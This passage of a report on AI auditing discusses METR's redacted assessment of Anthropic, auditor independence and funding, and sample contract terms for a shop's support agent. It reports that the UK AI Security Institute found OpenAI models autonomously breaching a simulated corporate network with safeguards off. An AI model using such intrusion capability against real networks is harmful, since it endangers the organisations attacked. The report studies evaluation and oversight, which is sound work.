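A reader who doesn't trust METR can still use the published part. Its main figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. On this evidence alone, it is fairly safe to say that scores are rising faster than before, but a doubling of the rate is only one of several possibilities.

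To accept METR's conclusion, a reader has to trust its judgement of the hidden material. METR admits that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. So the redacted pages probably don't contain a number that would settle the argument. Mowshowitz reads the assessment as implying that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but nobody else can correct a case that only one organisation has seen. A second auditor with the same access would be the closest equivalent to the FDA's reanalysis of drug data. Mowshowitz also suggests that Congress obtain the full report.

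A finding like this is good enough to justify a closer look or to plan around a range such as 1.3 to 3, but it would be a poor basis for a decision that depends on whether the figure is 1.8 or 2.2.

### How the UK institute stated its conditions

An auditor can withhold details and still describe a test's conditions precisely. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. It stated that the models' safeguards were off, that nobody was defending the network, and that a set-up mistake had given the models more initial access than intended.

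These conditions limit the result to what the models can do against a hardened but undefended network with their safeguards off, and customers don't get them that way. The institute (AISI) has given a similar warning about its simulated networks, which lack active defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms. The admission about the set-up is the most unusual, because it weakens a striking result and outsiders might never have found the mistake. A careful reader would also want to know how many runs did not finish, and why, because the result covers only "every completed run".

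### Who pays, and who may publish

A vendor that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing all financial relationships, setting standard terms that stop companies from shopping around, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also call for urgent exploration of other ways to pay for audits.

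METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR raised other funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The British government funds the UK institute. But evaluators that take no fee can still depend on companies for access, and they can't do much of their work without access to the leading models.

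Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

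The arrangement announced in October 2026 brings Anthropic and METR closer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises a METR team access much like an employee's. It also requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Kanehiro Akinai (2026) writes in a Japanese news report that Anthropic gave the six METR staff company hardware and a place to work. Using the company's machines may be the safest way to protect its secrets, but it makes the evaluators operationally dependent on Anthropic to some extent.

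METR's published findings are some evidence against capture. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. The November findings were also unflattering. Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the access and that METR can't order it to do anything. But METR can still embarrass the company by publishing criticism, though this is a weaker power than a bank regulator has.

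Auditors' right to publish has improved faster than their authority. In October, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. In November, it could remove only non-public information, and METR could tell readers when it had. A buyer who sees a vendor's audit should ask who paid for it, what the auditor saw, what the vendor could remove, and whether it removed anything.

### Contract terms for an ordinary buyer

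The kitchenware shop won't get eleven weeks inside the vendor's offices, but it can require a small part of such an audit in its contract. These terms are examples, and a lawyer should adapt them.

| Term | Possible wording for Tilda |
|---|---|
| Access to logs | The vendor keeps the full log of every ticket for 12 months and supplies any log within five working days |
| Notice of changes | The vendor gives 14 days' notice before changing the model, harness or instructions, and records which version handled each ticket |
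| Human operators | Each month, the vendor reports the share of tickets on which anyone outside the shop, including a contractor, saw or changed anything before Tilda finished |
| Right to retest | The shop may send up to 100 test tickets a month, free of charge and without warning, through its ordinary account |
| Acceptance test | The set-up fee is due when Tilda gets at least 94 of 100 new delivery questions right, with no serious error |

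The pass mark is 94 out of 100 because that is the lowest score whose 95% confidence interval stays above the shop's break-even rate of 87%. An agent that is right 97% of the time would pass the test about 97% of the time, and one that is right only 87% of the time would pass about 2% of the time, so both sides face little risk of a wrong result.

The vendor will sometimes need to fix a security hole faster than 14 days' notice allows. The contract can permit this if the vendor reports the change within a day and lets the shop retest. The contract should also define "change" broadly enough to include cases where the vendor's system passes a request to a different model, as happened to the debugging test that Saxton described.

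The report on human operators is the hardest to verify, because the vendor writes it. But it's a definite statement in a contract, so the shop can claim its money back if the report is false. The shop can also compare the reported figure with response times at night, or ask for the logs of 20 random tickets and look for actions that no software took.

A small shop may have too little bargaining power to get all five terms. It should hold out longest for the acceptance test and the logs, since it can check the outcomes in its own payment system and needs the logs to understand the failures. If the vendor refuses to promise notice of changes, the shop can sign for one month at a time and keep sending a few test tickets of its own.
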